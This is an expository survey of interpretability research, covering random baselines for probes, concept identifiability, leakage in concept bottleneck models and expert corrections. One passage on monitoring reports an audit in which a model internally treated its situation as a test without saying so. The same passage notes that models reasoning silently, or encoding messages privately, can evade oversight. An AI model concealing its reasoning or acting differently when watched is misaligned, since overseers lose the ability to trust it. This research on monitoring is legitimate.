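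The same thing can happen with inputs. *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability*, an online post, describes a model with two inputs that computes its output from only one of them. If the two inputs are always equal in the data, an explanation that names the wrong one can pass a formal test in which interventions on the explanation must match interventions on the model. The explanation fails when the inputs differ. One commenter suggested adding the condition "the inputs are equal" to the explanation. The post's author agreed that this would make the explanation's predictions correct, but not that it would make the explanation a good account of how the model works.

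*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also compares trained networks with random ones. For each task, the researchers trained probes on a real network and on 100 copies with random weights. If k of the random copies do at least as well as the real one, the p-value is (1 + k)/101.

The first task was to tell positive sentences from negative ones in film reviews, using the activations of BERT, an early language model. Probes on every layer did far better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the random copies. The second task was to identify parts of speech, and only BERT's middle layers beat the random copies. The third task was to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names, using Pythia-160m, a small language model. Probes on the word vectors that enter the model explained about 45% of the variation. Passing the vectors through random layers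 lowered this to about 38%, while the trained layers raised it slightly, so the trained model was clearly ahead by the last layers.

A random network can do well on such tasks because it scrambles a sentence's words without losing them, so a probe can still pick out "awful". According to the paper, BERT's other layers also contain information about parts of speech. Much of this information is already present in the words, so a comparison with guessing credits the network with information it did not compute. Both models are tiny by current standards, so the exact figures are poor evidence about newer models, but the baseline takes little enough compute to use on those too.

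### Why activations alone do not determine the concepts

The last question in the table, about which concepts lie behind the activations, matters most for concept-based methods. Suppose a network's activations reflect two concepts, sentiment (s) and topic (t), each as a number. A researcher who doesn't know this trains an autoencoder, a network that compresses the activations into two numbers and then reconstructs them. It might learn s and t. It might equally well learn

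u = s + t and v = s − t.

u and v preserve all the information in s and t, since s = (u + v)/2 and t = (u − v)/2, so the reconstruction is just as good. But if the researcher mistakes u for sentiment and raises it by 1 while holding v fixed, she raises both sentiment and topic by 0.5.

More data of the same kind won't help. If s and t are independent and follow the same bell curve, then u and v are also independent and follow bell curves, so even the statistics of the two versions look alike. Joshi and colleagues cite proofs from 1999 and 2019 that, without further assumptions, nobody can recover hidden variables from unlabelled data in general, because any invertible remixing of one solution is another solution.

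Some remixing is harmless. A linear classifier can compute s from u and v, so it performs equally well with either pair. Joshi and colleagues suggest that steering may require only the right group of dimensions for a concept, while editing a single piece of knowledge requires the individual dimensions. *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning* (2026) proves that, for a set of linear prediction tasks, data from several tasks can determine the space the concepts span, but not which axes within it are the concepts.

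Labels are the simplest remedy, and CBMs rely on them. Researchers in causal representation learning study what can replace labels. They try to recover the hidden variables that generated the data, and usually the causal relations between them and their directions, and they prove when this is possible. They usually rely on data from several environments, pairs of examples in which something has changed, and an assumption that few things are connected or change at once.

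### Recovering only the concepts of interest

Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues (2024) point out in *Learning Interpretable Concepts* that most guarantees of recovering every hidden variable require about as many environments as there are hidden dimensions. If images depend on 1,000 hidden dimensions, someone who cares about only five concepts would still need about 1,000 datasets.

They prove that n concepts typically need only n + 2 datasets, so seven are enough for five concepts. One is an ordinary collection of images. Each of the others contains images selected for certain concept values, such as dark red objects or small objects. The theorem assumes that:

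- different hidden values always produce different images, through a smooth function that can otherwise be as complicated as it likes;
- each concept is a direction in the hidden space, and no concept is a combination of the others;
- errors in selecting the images follow a bell curve;
- the datasets are varied enough, so that for any two concepts, some dataset selects for the first without selecting for the second.

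Under these conditions, anyone who fits the data perfectly must have found the right concepts, although the data don't determine their order, scale or zero point. This holds even if the researcher doesn't know which concepts each dataset selected for, but the other 995 dimensions remain unknown.

This is a much smaller goal than recovering a causal model. The datasets are observational, since selecting images of red objects does not change the color of any object, so the theorem does not determine which concepts cause which. A researcher could recover "smoker" and "cough" this way and still not know whether treating the cough prevents cancer. Researchers use "identification" for both recovering a concept and determining its effects in the world, but these are separate problems.

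On simulated data with two to four concepts, Rajendran and colleagues recovered concept values that correlated with the true ones at 0.86 to 0.98. They also applied their ideas to truthfulness in LLaMA, a 7-billion-parameter language model. Their steering method raised LLaMA's score on a multiple-choice truthfulness test from 25.7% to 29.5%, compared with 28.8% for an existing method, and changed the model's outputs more than the existing method did. For this test they assumed that training had already given LLaMA a linear representation of truth, so the modest gain doesn't confirm the theorem.

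### Paired texts and sparse changes

Language models rarely come with datasets selected by concept. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues, 2025) instead uses pairs of texts, such as "pretty pink round matte frame" and "ugly grey round metallic frame". Five concepts describe each text in this pair, and three of them change, but nobody has to label which three.

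The method subtracts the activations for one text from those for the other, so whatever stays the same cancels out. It then trains an autoencoder to reconstruct the difference from as few changed features as possible. In the sentiment and topic example, suppose a third of the pairs differ only in sentiment, a third only in topic and a third in both. Described with s and t, an average of 1⅓ numbers change per pair. With u and v, both numbers almost always change, so the average is about 2. Requiring as few changes as possible therefore favours s and t, the true concepts, over u and v.

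The proof that this works in general depends on four assumptions:

1. The activations are a linear function of the concepts.
2. Different combinations of the changing concepts produce different activations, which means there can't be more of these concepts than activations.
3. The changes in the data cover every direction that the concepts allow.
4. For each concept, the pairs in which it stays fixed include, between them, changes in every other concept. The sizes of the changes must also vary continuously.

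If sentiment and topic always change together, the fourth assumption fails. Both descriptions then have two changed numbers, so counting changes no longer distinguishes them. The assumption allows concepts to be correlated, and it can hold even if all but one of them change in every pair. The theorem also requires the limit on the number of changed features to equal the true average, which nobody knows for real text.

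Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, compared sparse shift autoencoders with other methods on generated sentences whose voice, tense, sentiment and domain they knew. They made positive sentiment and scientific subject matter increasingly correlated in the training sentences. Sparse shift autoencoders were the best or nearly the best of the methods that don't use labels, and their scores held steady as the correlation grew. Probes trained on labels scored higher until the correlation reached 0.9, so labeling is the better choice for a researcher who already knows which concepts she wants.

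The same tests showed that features can match concepts well without giving separate control over them. Most sparse-autoencoder features tracked only one concept, but it generally took about ten features to capture a concept fully. Changing the single best feature for a concept often changed several other concepts as well.

### The causal-minimality result

In *Beyond the Black Box*, Kong, Xie and colleagues (2025) apply causal minimality, the principle that the true causal model is the simplest one that explains the data, to text-to-image models. They treat a high-level concept such as "bicycle" as an effect of its parts. Wheels, a frame and handlebars make a bicycle only in certain arrangements, so the parts depend on one another in pictures of bicycles, just as two causes of a shared effect (a collider) become dependent once the effect is known.

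Their theorem states that each learned variable will match exactly one true concept, at every level from whole objects down to details. It requires four conditions:

- the image contains all the information about the concepts;
- the probabilities vary smoothly;
- the parts respond in sufficiently different ways when the higher-level concept changes;
- connections are sparse, so that for each part there is a group of higher-level concepts that have only that part in common.

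The fitted model must also have no more connections than the true one. If bicycles and cars shared only wheels, for example, comparing them would single out "wheel". The model would learn knights and horses as one concept if they always appeared together.

To apply this, Kong and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders at three stages of image generation in the image model Stable Diffusion and used a causal discovery algorithm to link the features. They expected features from the early stage to be more abstract, because the image is still mostly noise. The strongest feature covered 53% of the picture on average at the early stage and 27% at the late one. In one graph, changing a feature for a cat's whole face altered the face and the fur, while changing a feature for the eyes altered only the eyes. They also used such features to stop the model from producing nudity. On one set of prompts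 designed to provoke it, the share of images that a detector flagged fell from 98.7% to 0.7%.

These results show that the features are useful for control. They are weaker evidence that the features are the true concepts, because a real image model has no list of true concepts to check them against. The theorem limits the number of connections to the true number, but in practice the researchers set how many features may be active. Changing this setting changed the graph from densely connected to one with too few parts to explain a cat's face.

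### Judging tools by their use

If guarantees rest on assumptions that nobody can fully check, it may be better to ask whether a tool works. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) describe how their team at Google DeepMind moved from ambitious reverse-engineering of networks to choosing practical problems and measuring progress by results.

Anthropic's interpretability team has made a similar change. Its long-term aim was to break networks down into understandable components and explain how these work together. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now focuses more on work likely to help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is urgency. Newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading what they write is becoming a less dependable way to catch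 misbehaviour.

Lindsey thinks this makes it more urgent to monitor a model's internal activations directly. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that makes activations readable by translating them into text. A language model turns an activation into a written description, and a second model tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. Training rewards both models for an accurate reconstruction. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions helped reveal cases in which the model internally represented its situation as a test but its output did not mention this.

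The training does not directly reward true descriptions. In principle, the two models could develop a private code in which "angry" means something else, much as u and v can replace s and t. This is probably less likely because both start as copies of a model that can already use English. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions became more informative during training, and they checked their audit findings with independent methods.

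Some researchers think it is too early to retreat from full explanations. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* proposes, as a working hypothesis, that most individual neurons are understandable as they are. In an early image network, almost no neurons in the last layer seemed interpretable, but after ordinary improvements to the architecture, 99% to 100% of them were. If this holds widely, researchers could use the network's own neurons instead of choosing between rival ways of rewriting its activations, though they would still need interventions to find out how each neuron affects the output.

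Joshi and colleagues reply to the pragmatists that success on a test is informative about other situations only if it rules out explanations that would pass the test and fail elsewhere. Suppose a team builds a sentiment filter that reads u, the sum of sentiment and topic, and tests it only on film reviews. Topic barely varies there, so the filter works almost perfectly. Topic does vary in news articles, so the filter's output changes with topic even when sentiment stays the same. Joshi and colleagues point to real failures of this kind, including edits to a model's knowledge that disappear when someone rephrases the question, and probes that stop working on new kinds of data.

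*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* agrees with the pragmatists that no single explanation of a network is correct for every purpose. It adds that a spurious explanation can still pass a test of usefulness if the test has no random baseline or measure of uncertainty.

The assumptions of identifiability theorems can also hold for the training texts and fail under new conditions. In practice, the theorems help a team decide what to check, such as whether sentiment and topic ever vary separately in its data. A pragmatic team that tests its filter on reviews, news and letters would probably discover any confusion between the two without a theorem. But it can't test under conditions that don't exist yet, as with a monitor meant for a more capable model than any it can test today.

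## Whether concept scores carry only the meaning of their labels

The three views disagree about causes, but they all require a score labelled "black wings" to measure only that property. If the score also contains information about the bird's species, a problem called leakage, a user who overwrites it changes more than she intended, and a causal arrow from it to another concept no longer describes a relation between the two labelled properties.

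Suppose a classifier has to tell four equally common species apart and has only one concept, "black wings". The species also differ in size, but nobody has labelled size.

| Species | Black wings? | Size | Model's "black wings" score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raven | Yes | Large | 0.97 |
| Crow | Yes | Small | 0.91 |
| Gull | No | Large | 0.09 |
| Tern | No | Small | 0.03 |

If any score above 0.5 counts as a yes, the concept prediction is right every time. Given only the true yes or no, the second part of the model, f, could narrow the answer to two species but would have to guess between them, and would be right half the time. With the scores, it can be right every time because 0.91 identifies a crow and 0.97 a raven, although a user would see only that both birds have black wings.

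Joint training rewards this leakage. The usual penalty for giving the correct answer a probability of p is −ln p, so the average concept penalty for these four scores is about 0.06. Separating the species reduces the answer penalty by up to ln 2, or about 0.69. Leakage can therefore lower the total penalty even when concept errors count as much as answer errors, and Koh and colleagues gave concept errors a weight of only 0.01 on the bird data.

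### Early evidence from knees, digits and birds

In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) trained models on the knee X-rays with just one of the ten concepts at a time. If a concept's score carried only the meaning of its label, the model should do about as well as one given the concept's true value. Models given the true value predicted the grade with an error of 0.59 to 0.80, depending on the concept. The jointly trained models had errors of only 0.44 to 0.50, close to the 0.42 they reached with all ten concepts, so their scores must have carried far more information about the grade than the labels did. Sequential and independent training gave errors much closer to those with true values, and Margeloiu and colleagues suggested that independent training might be the only scheme that works as intended.

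Concept scores can carry more than the meaning of their labels even when the concept predictor is trained without the task's answers. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021), Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues removed the fours and fives from a set of handwritten digit images and used "is a four" and "is a five" as the only concepts. The task was to tell odd digits from even ones. Both concepts are false for every remaining image, so a model that relied on their true values would be right 50% of the time. The team trained the concept predictor first, froze it, and then trained a second network on its probabilities. That network was right 69% of the time.

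The extra information arises because the probability a classifier gives to "four" depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between fours and everything else, so it also indicates where the image lies among the other digits. The "four" score had a correlation of −0.72 with the main direction in which the images vary, and that direction alone predicts whether the digit is odd or even with 86% accuracy. A score that faithfully reflects how much an image resembles a four will therefore leak information even if training does not reward leakage.

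Mahinpei and colleagues also tested the effect of leaving out a concept. They trained models to predict whether at least two of three independent numbers were positive, but labelled the signs of only two. Those two signs determine the answer half the time. A network given the true values of the two labelled signs had an AUC of 0.875, where AUC is the chance that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one. A jointly trained CBM with the same two concepts reached 0.999. Each of the CBM's two concept scores also predicted the missing sign with an AUC of about 0.75, against 0.5 for guessing. Adding an unlabelled unit for the missing concept did not help reliably, because the unit often failed to learn it and sometimes learned the labelled concepts instead.

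Rounding every score to yes or no would give the crow and raven the same scores. But Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of random, meaningless yes-or-no concepts could capture a good deal of information about the digit images. Tapli and colleagues used Roman-law terms to classify pictures, which suggests that scores on a long list of concepts may also carry more than the meaning of their labels.

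The other early finding was about where in the image the scores come from. Margeloiu and colleagues drew saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect a model's output. The maps highlighted the whole bird for "wing pattern" and missed the leg for "leg colour", even in independently trained models. The team cautioned that existing saliency methods may not suit concept models.

The bird labels may also be partly responsible, because Koh and colleagues gave every bird of a species the same labels, so a crow's beak predicts the label "black wings" just as well as its wings do. *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?* (2024) makes the related objection that without tests on data labelled image by image, readers may wrongly assume that CBMs can't use the relevant part of an image. Using the wrong part of an image is a separate problem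 from leakage. A score for "black wings" could contain exactly the information in its label and still be computed from the beak, and so be wrong for a crow with white wings.

### Limiting a score to its concept

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) point out in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* that the training penalty on concepts does not prevent leakage, because it only requires each component of the concept layer to predict its concept. The component can still contain other information, just as a full postal address contains the street as well as the country.

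Their remedy uses mutual information. I(A; B) is the amount by which learning A reduces uncertainty about B, measured here in bits, and I(A; B | C) is the same amount for someone who already knows C. Write zⱼ for the component that represents concept cⱼ, and x for the image. The quantity to remove is

I(zⱼ; x | cⱼ),

which is whatever the component still reveals about the image once the concept's true value is known. In the bird example it is one bit, because someone who knows that the wings are black can still use the score to tell a crow from a raven.

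This quantity is hard to compute for a large network, so Almudévar and colleagues add a term to the training loss that bounds it from above:

γ · Σⱼ E[ KL( p(zⱼ | x) ‖ q(zⱼ | cⱼ) ) ].

Here p(zⱼ | x) is the distribution of the component for one image, and q(zⱼ | cⱼ) is a learned distribution shared by all images with the same concept value. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, measures how far the first is from the second and is zero when they match. E averages over the images, and γ sets the strength of the penalty. If both distributions are bell curves with the same standard deviation σ, the divergence for an image is the squared distance between their centres divided by 2σ². The average penalty is zero only when the distributions for all black-winged birds have the same centre, whatever the species.

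The resulting models leaked less and predicted the concepts about as well as before, but they were less accurate on the final task. The bird example shows why such a loss can be unavoidable. Once crows and ravens get the same score, f again can't distinguish them, so its accuracy falls from 100% to 50%.

*Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a related method that penalizes I(x; c), the total information the concept layer holds about the image, while preserving what the layer holds about the answer. This discourages the model from storing irrelevant detail, such as the background. But the trade-off alone does not discourage leakage of the distinction between crow and raven, because that distinction is relevant to the answer. The penalty from Almudévar and colleagues targets it directly.

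### Two leakage scores

To compare models, researchers need a number for leakage. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, define one score for extra information about the answer and another for extra information about other concepts. With ĉ for a predicted concept, c for its true value, y for the answer and H for entropy (the total uncertainty about a variable), a common way of writing them is:

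- **Concepts-task leakage (CTL)** for concept i is [I(ĉᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ; y)] / H(y), or zero if that is negative.
- **Interconcept leakage (ICL)** for concepts i and j is [I(ĉᵢ; ĉⱼ) − I(cᵢ; cⱼ)] / √(H(ĉᵢ)·H(ĉⱼ)), or zero if that is negative.

Averaging over concepts, or over pairs of concepts, gives a figure for the whole model.

In the bird example, four equally likely species make H(y) two bits. The true wing label supplies one bit and the leaky score supplies both, so the CTL is (2 − 1)/2 = 0.5. A second concept, "large", has scores that leak nothing. Whether a bird has black wings doesn't predict its size, so the true concepts share no information. But the leaky wing score determines the size exactly, so the two scores share one bit and the ICL is 1/√(2 × 1), or about 0.71.

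Subtracting the information in the true concepts matters because real concepts overlap. If most large birds in a dataset had black wings, an accurate "black wings" score would also help predict size, and that would not count as leakage.

Parisini and colleagues found that the two scores strongly predict how a model responds when people correct its concepts, and that leakier models respond worse. They trace leakage to several causes, including too little weight on concept errors, an incomplete concept set and a final stage that is too simple for the task. Even with a complete concept set, a final stage that only adds up weighted scores can't compute from the true concept values whether exactly one of two concepts is present, but g can compensate by shifting the scores when both are present. Leakage can then improve the model's predictions.

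A model can score low simply because it does not use its concepts to predict the answer. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports both measures for four kinds of concept model. An ordinary CBM had a CTL of 0.052, and a concept embedding model had 0.098. An energy-based model scored lowest, with a CTL of 0.002 and an ICL of zero. That model predicts the answer directly from the image, so there was no reason for its concept scores to carry extra information. These are single training runs, so small differences are unreliable, but the explanation for the energy-based model's low scores does not depend on a small difference.

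Both measures also assess concepts one or two at a time, so they could miss information that several scores carry only in combination. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tests the whole concept layer at once by retraining the model after giving each image the concept labels of another image chosen at random. This keeps the frequency of each label and the combinations in which labels occur, but the labels no longer carry any information about the image or its class. A model that relies on concept values alone should then do no better than chance, which would be 25% in the bird example. The paper's own model, which represents dependencies between concepts, passed this test. A label-free CBM leaked strongly because its final stage predicted the class from small differences in concept activations.

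### A multimodal model trained against leakage

Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, use the task-leakage score as a training penalty. Their model, f-CBM, classifies items that combine text and an image, such as news articles with photographs. For each concept, the penalty is

[ (I(ĉᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ; y)) / H(y) ]².

Squaring the difference also penalises a score that carries less information about the answer than the true concept does. To estimate the mutual information during training, Moreau and colleagues place a small bell curve on each example's score and add up the curves, which gives a smooth estimate suitable for gradient descent. They also replace the linear final stage with one that learns a separate curve for each concept, so a concept can matter a lot up to some level and little beyond it.

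The table shows results with the smaller of the two base networks. The bird task here has only 15 species. CT-CBM is a rival method that selects a subset of the concepts and uses a side channel during training, then removes the channel.

| Model | News accuracy | News CTL | Bird accuracy | Bird CTL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black box | 98.5% | – | 91.3% | – |
| Independent CBM | 97.3% | 0.027 | 66.2% | 0.032 |
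| Label-free CBM | 98.1% | 0.388 | 69.8% | 0.063 |
| CT-CBM | 98.3% | 0.377 | 70.2% | 0.029 |
| f-CBM | 97.7% | 0.005 | 79.3% | 0.026 |

On the news data, f-CBM nearly eliminated task leakage and lost less than one percentage point of accuracy compared with the black box. In separate tests of each part, adding the penalty reduced task leakage from 0.279 to 0.075 and accuracy from 98.18% to 97.97%. The more flexible final stage reduced leakage from 0.208 to 0.145 with little change in accuracy, which fits the idea that a final stage that is too simple causes leakage. Leakage between concepts also fell, although the penalty does not target it.

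The scores for the concept "athletic performance" show this change. They should be high for sports articles and equally low for articles about food, music and technology. Early in training, the scores for those three subjects formed separate clusters, so f could use them to distinguish food articles from music articles. By the end of training, the clusters had almost merged.

On the bird data, f-CBM was still 12 percentage points less accurate than the black box. With the larger base network, its accuracy reached 85.3%, but its CTL was 0.045. The independent CBM had a CTL of 0.025 and predicted the concepts much more accurately.

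Both leakage scores also assume that the concept labels are correct. A language model proposed the 195 news concepts, and other models labelled each article by how similar its text and image were to each concept's name. If recipes and concert reviews differ systematically in their similarity to the phrase "athletic performance", that difference is part of the "true" value and does not count as leakage. A CTL near zero means that the concept scores carry no more information about the answer than these labels do, so its usefulness depends on how good the labels are.

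### The case for some leakage

News categories are easy to tell apart with 195 concepts, but with fewer concepts or a harder task, removing leakage can make a model much less accurate. De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026) observe in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* that models with concepts chosen in advance often perform much worse than black boxes once researchers control for leakage.

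Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) argues in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* that researchers should stop trying to eliminate leakage. Real concept sets are almost always incomplete, because labels are expensive and nobody can list every relevant concept beforehand. An accurate model then has to get the missing information to f by another route. Espinosa Zarlenga considers this leakage benign if it meets two conditions.

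Each concept's representation consists of a part c̄ᵢ, which changes when someone corrects the concept, and a remainder rᵢ, which does not. The symbol r denotes all the remainders together, c₋ᵢ the true values of every concept except i, and ĉ₋ᵢ the representations of those other concepts.

**Sufficiency** requires I(y; r | c) ≈ I(y; x | c). The remainders must contain all the information about the answer that is in the image but not in the named concepts.

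**Localisation** requires I(y; c̄ᵢ | rᵢ, ĉ₋ᵢ) ≈ I(y; cᵢ | c₋ᵢ). The concept's contribution to the answer must be in the part that a correction changes, with no copy elsewhere.

In the bird example, where "black wings" is the only concept, suppose the wing score is now strictly yes or no and a side channel holds the remaining information. Each condition then requires one bit.

| What the side channel carries | Sufficiency: I(y; r \| c) | Localisation: I(y; c̄ \| r) | Best possible accuracy |
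|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 bits | 1 bit | 50% |
| Size | 1 bit | 1 bit | 100% |
| The species | 1 bit | 0 bits | 100% |

Only the middle row meets both conditions. In the last row, f can ignore the wing score because the side channel already identifies the bird. The original leaky score, with 0.91 for a crow and 0.97 for a raven, combines wing and size information in one number, so a user who overwrites it also erases the size information.

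To encourage sufficiency, Espinosa Zarlenga adds the model's error on the answer after every concept has been set to its true value:

L_int = E[ L_Y( f(g(x | C := c)), y ) ].

A short proof shows that minimising this loss maximises I(y; r | c) if corrections are already localised and f is flexible enough to represent the true probabilities. The loss does not enforce localisation, which Espinosa Zarlenga considers hard to optimise directly. The paper hypothesises that localisation tends to emerge anyway, because neural networks tend towards simple solutions and it is simpler for f to read a concept from where the correction puts it than for g to encode it a second time.

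An experiment on an otherwise opaque network gives this some support. The training procedure set chosen neurons to true concept values, as L_int requires, but never penalised the neurons for mispredicting the concepts. The neurons still learned to predict the concepts, with an average AUC of 0.81.

The main experiment used the bird data with 22 of the 112 concepts. An independently trained CBM, which leaks very little, identified the species 47.6% of the time. A hybrid model with 500 additional unlabelled units, trained with L_int, reached 73.3%. The two models predicted the concepts almost equally well, with AUCs of 0.939 and 0.937.

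Espinosa Zarlenga then asked whether the two models use the concepts in the same way. Both have a linear final stage, so the five inputs with the largest weights for each species can be compared. On average, the two models shared 4.31 of the five. Two independent CBMs trained from different random starting points shared 4.45, which is not significantly different. Without L_int, the hybrid model shared only 2.01 with the independent one.

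This is good evidence that the named concepts still have an important role in the hybrid model. It is weaker evidence that the model's reasons are the same, because it leaves out the other units, and hundreds of small weights can together outweigh five large ones. The hybrid model was 26 percentage points more accurate than the independent model, which had the same 22 concepts and predicted them just as well, so the extra accuracy probably comes from the other units.

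Espinosa Zarlenga also argues that critics who call leaky models less interpretable have not given a testable definition of the term. Some critics now have, including Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues, who require that the output depend only on shared concepts. A model with 500 unlabelled inputs fails this condition by design. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that when concepts are missing, a model without leakage can't fully explain its predictions either. This seems to confuse explaining the correct label with explaining the model's prediction. If size isn't on its list of concepts, a strict bottleneck can't explain why a bird really is a raven, but its prediction still follows entirely from the concepts on the list, and a user can check this. The hybrid model gives up that property in exchange for accuracy.

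Whether the extra accuracy justifies 500 unlabelled inputs depends on what the model is for. A birdwatcher would probably accept them, but a lender that has to show its model ignores gender would be unwise to do so.

Calling leakage "benign" also does not mean that a model will respond well to corrections. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that this depends on f as well as on the two conditions. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), including Espinosa Zarlenga, prove in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* that corrections can do harm even when localisation holds exactly and sufficiency almost holds.

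The conditions are also useful for examining models with concept graphs. The input-dependent weights of a Causally Reliable CBM may bring it close to sufficiency. But if those weights also carry signs of a named concept, as in the bronchitis example, localisation fails even if the causal graph is right.

### What a user can infer from a concept score

Suppose a model predicts its concepts accurately, has CTL and ICL scores near zero, and drops to chance when retrained on shuffled labels. A user can then treat a "black wings" score of 0.97 as a prediction only about black wings, as the labellers used the term. She still needs to change the score and rerun f to find out whether the answer depends on it, as the energy-based model's near-zero leakage shows. She also can't tell whether the model based the score on the wings or the beak, which matters if she expects unusual birds.

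With benign leakage, each score still stands for its concept, but the answer no longer depends only on the scores. If the model chooses "raven" over "crow", the user can't assume that any concept on the list made the difference, and she can't work out the answer from the scores as she could with a strict bottleneck. She also has to trust, in part, that the leakage is benign, because nobody has a practical way to measure localisation in a large model whose remainders have many dimensions. Evidence from familiar images may not apply to unfamiliar ones, since *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* reports that leaky models can stop benefiting properly from corrections when the inputs are unlike the training data.

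If nobody has measured leakage, high concept accuracy shows only that the score predicts the label. The difference between scores of 0.91 and 0.97 might reflect a blurred photograph, a slightly greyer wing or the species itself. One check that takes little compute is to train the final stage once on the scores and once on the same scores rounded to yes or no, then compare the accuracies. Mahinpei and colleagues suggest treating a large gap as a sign that the concept set needs work. A gap shows that the model's answer depends on more than which concepts are present, but it does not prove leakage, because rounding also discards legitimate uncertainty about the concepts.

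## Whether human corrections help without a causal graph

In the example that introduced the concept bottleneck model (CBM), a radiologist sees that the model has mistaken an artefact for a bone spur and corrects the score, and the model then gives a more accurate grade. Koh and colleagues tested such corrections without a causal graph. A program, rather than a radiologist, made the corrections using the true concept values from the dataset.

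### Corrections with true labels

On the knee data, correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the error in the predicted grade, which ranges from 0 to 3, from over 0.4 to about 0.3. The independently trained model was slightly worse than the others before any correction and the best after all ten, because its f had been trained on true concept values.

Part of this gain comes from the task. Radiologists use these features to assign the grade, so correcting them gives the model some of the evidence behind the right answer. Most of the true values came from a single radiologist's reading, so Koh and colleagues suggested that one radiologist working with the model might do better than either alone, though they said only careful human studies could show this.

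On the bird data, a simulated expert corrected related concepts together, such as all the wing colours, and only when that part of the bird was visible. Accuracy rose substantially, but only after the expert had corrected several groups of concepts. The paper describes these results as optimistic because the expert never makes a mistake.

Some accurate models responded badly to corrections. When Koh and colleagues trained a joint knee model with very little weight on concept errors, replacing its concept scores with the true values slightly increased its error. Replacing the three-layer f with a linear one also made corrections less effective, although the two models were about equally accurate before correction. Koh and colleagues could not explain this.

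Correcting concepts with true labels can raise average accuracy while making some correct predictions wrong. In *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), the correction raises the score of every concept that an image's labels mark as present. On ImageNet, this increased accuracy from 81.7% to 87.1%. It fixed 41% of the errors but made 2.7% of the correct predictions wrong, so the model lost about three correct predictions for every ten it gained. On the bird data, accuracy rose from 76.5% to 83.2%, but the model lost more than five correct predictions for every ten it gained.

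### Which concept to correct first

An expert's time is expensive, so the order of corrections matters. Shin, Jo and colleagues (2023), in *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models*, compared several ways of choosing it. The simplest starts with the concepts whose predicted probability is closest to 0.5. Another estimates how much each correction would change the answer:

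(1 − p) · KL(ŷ₀ ‖ ŷ) + p · KL(ŷ₁ ‖ ŷ).

Here p is the predicted probability that the concept is present, ŷ is the current prediction, and ŷ₀ and ŷ₁ are the predictions after setting the concept to "absent" and "present".

On the bird data, halving the error took 12 corrections when the simulated expert started with the most uncertain concepts, and 43 in random order. The advantage shrank when the expert corrected whole groups of concepts at once, which took 7 of the 28 groups instead of 11. On photographs of skin conditions, the expected-change rule did best, but its lead over random order was smaller.

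The best order for correcting concepts also depends on the model's final stage, f. *Adaptive Test-Time Intervention for Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) replaces the linear final stage with small decision trees and ranks an image's concepts using the path the image takes through them. On bird photographs with misleading backgrounds, this model needed 7 corrections to match the accuracy that a linear model reached after 30.

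### Making a finished black box correctable

Laguna, Marcinkevičs and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models*, extended corrections to ordinary networks, using a small set of examples with concept labels. Their method works on the activations z at one layer of a trained network:

1. Train a probe, q, to predict the concepts from z.
2. When a user supplies concept values c′, search for new activations z′ that minimise λ·L_C(q(z′), c′) + d(z, z′). The first term measures disagreement with the user, and the second measures the distance from the original activations.
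3. Run the remaining layers on z′ to get a new answer.

Suppose a layer has two activations, 0.2 and 0.1, and the probe detects a spur when their sum reaches 1. The smallest edit that makes the probe detect a spur adds 0.35 to each. The remaining layers may also use these activations for something else, in which case the edit changes more than the spur, or they may not use the sum at all, in which case the edit does little.

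Laguna and colleagues therefore define a network's intervenability as its average loss before such edits minus its average loss after them. They increase it by retraining the remaining layers to predict well from edited activations, while leaving the earlier layers and the probe unchanged.

One experiment tested concept corrections on chest X-rays from a Boston hospital. The network predicted whether an X-ray showed any abnormality, and the concepts were 13 labels taken from radiologists' reports. Most of these labels name abnormalities, so their true values nearly determine the answer. Even so, correcting concepts in the original network did not help. After fine-tuning, corrections improved its predictions more than they improved a CBM's. Before any correction, the fine-tuned network had an AUC of 0.808, compared with 0.765 for the CBM and 0.789 for the original network.

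A doctor who wants a correctable model can get one without building a bottleneck. But fine-tuning trains the later layers to respond to the edits, so a correction that works after fine-tuning is not evidence that the original network used the concept.

### A correction is evidence

An ordinary CBM wastes information when concepts are related, because correcting one concept leaves the others unchanged. Suppose a model estimates from a patient's file that the probability of "smoker" is 0.3. Among patients like this one, 60% of smokers and 10% of non-smokers have a cough. The model has recorded no cough, and a doctor who has heard the patient coughing corrects it. The correction should raise the probability of "smoker" to 0.72, but an ordinary CBM leaves it at 0.3.

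The chance that such a patient smokes and coughs is 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18, and the chance that he coughs without smoking is 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07. Learning that the cough is real should therefore raise the probability of "smoker" to 0.18/0.25 = 0.72. If the doctor had instead made the patient cough, say with pepper, she would have learned nothing about whether he smokes, so the probability under do(cough) stays at 0.3.

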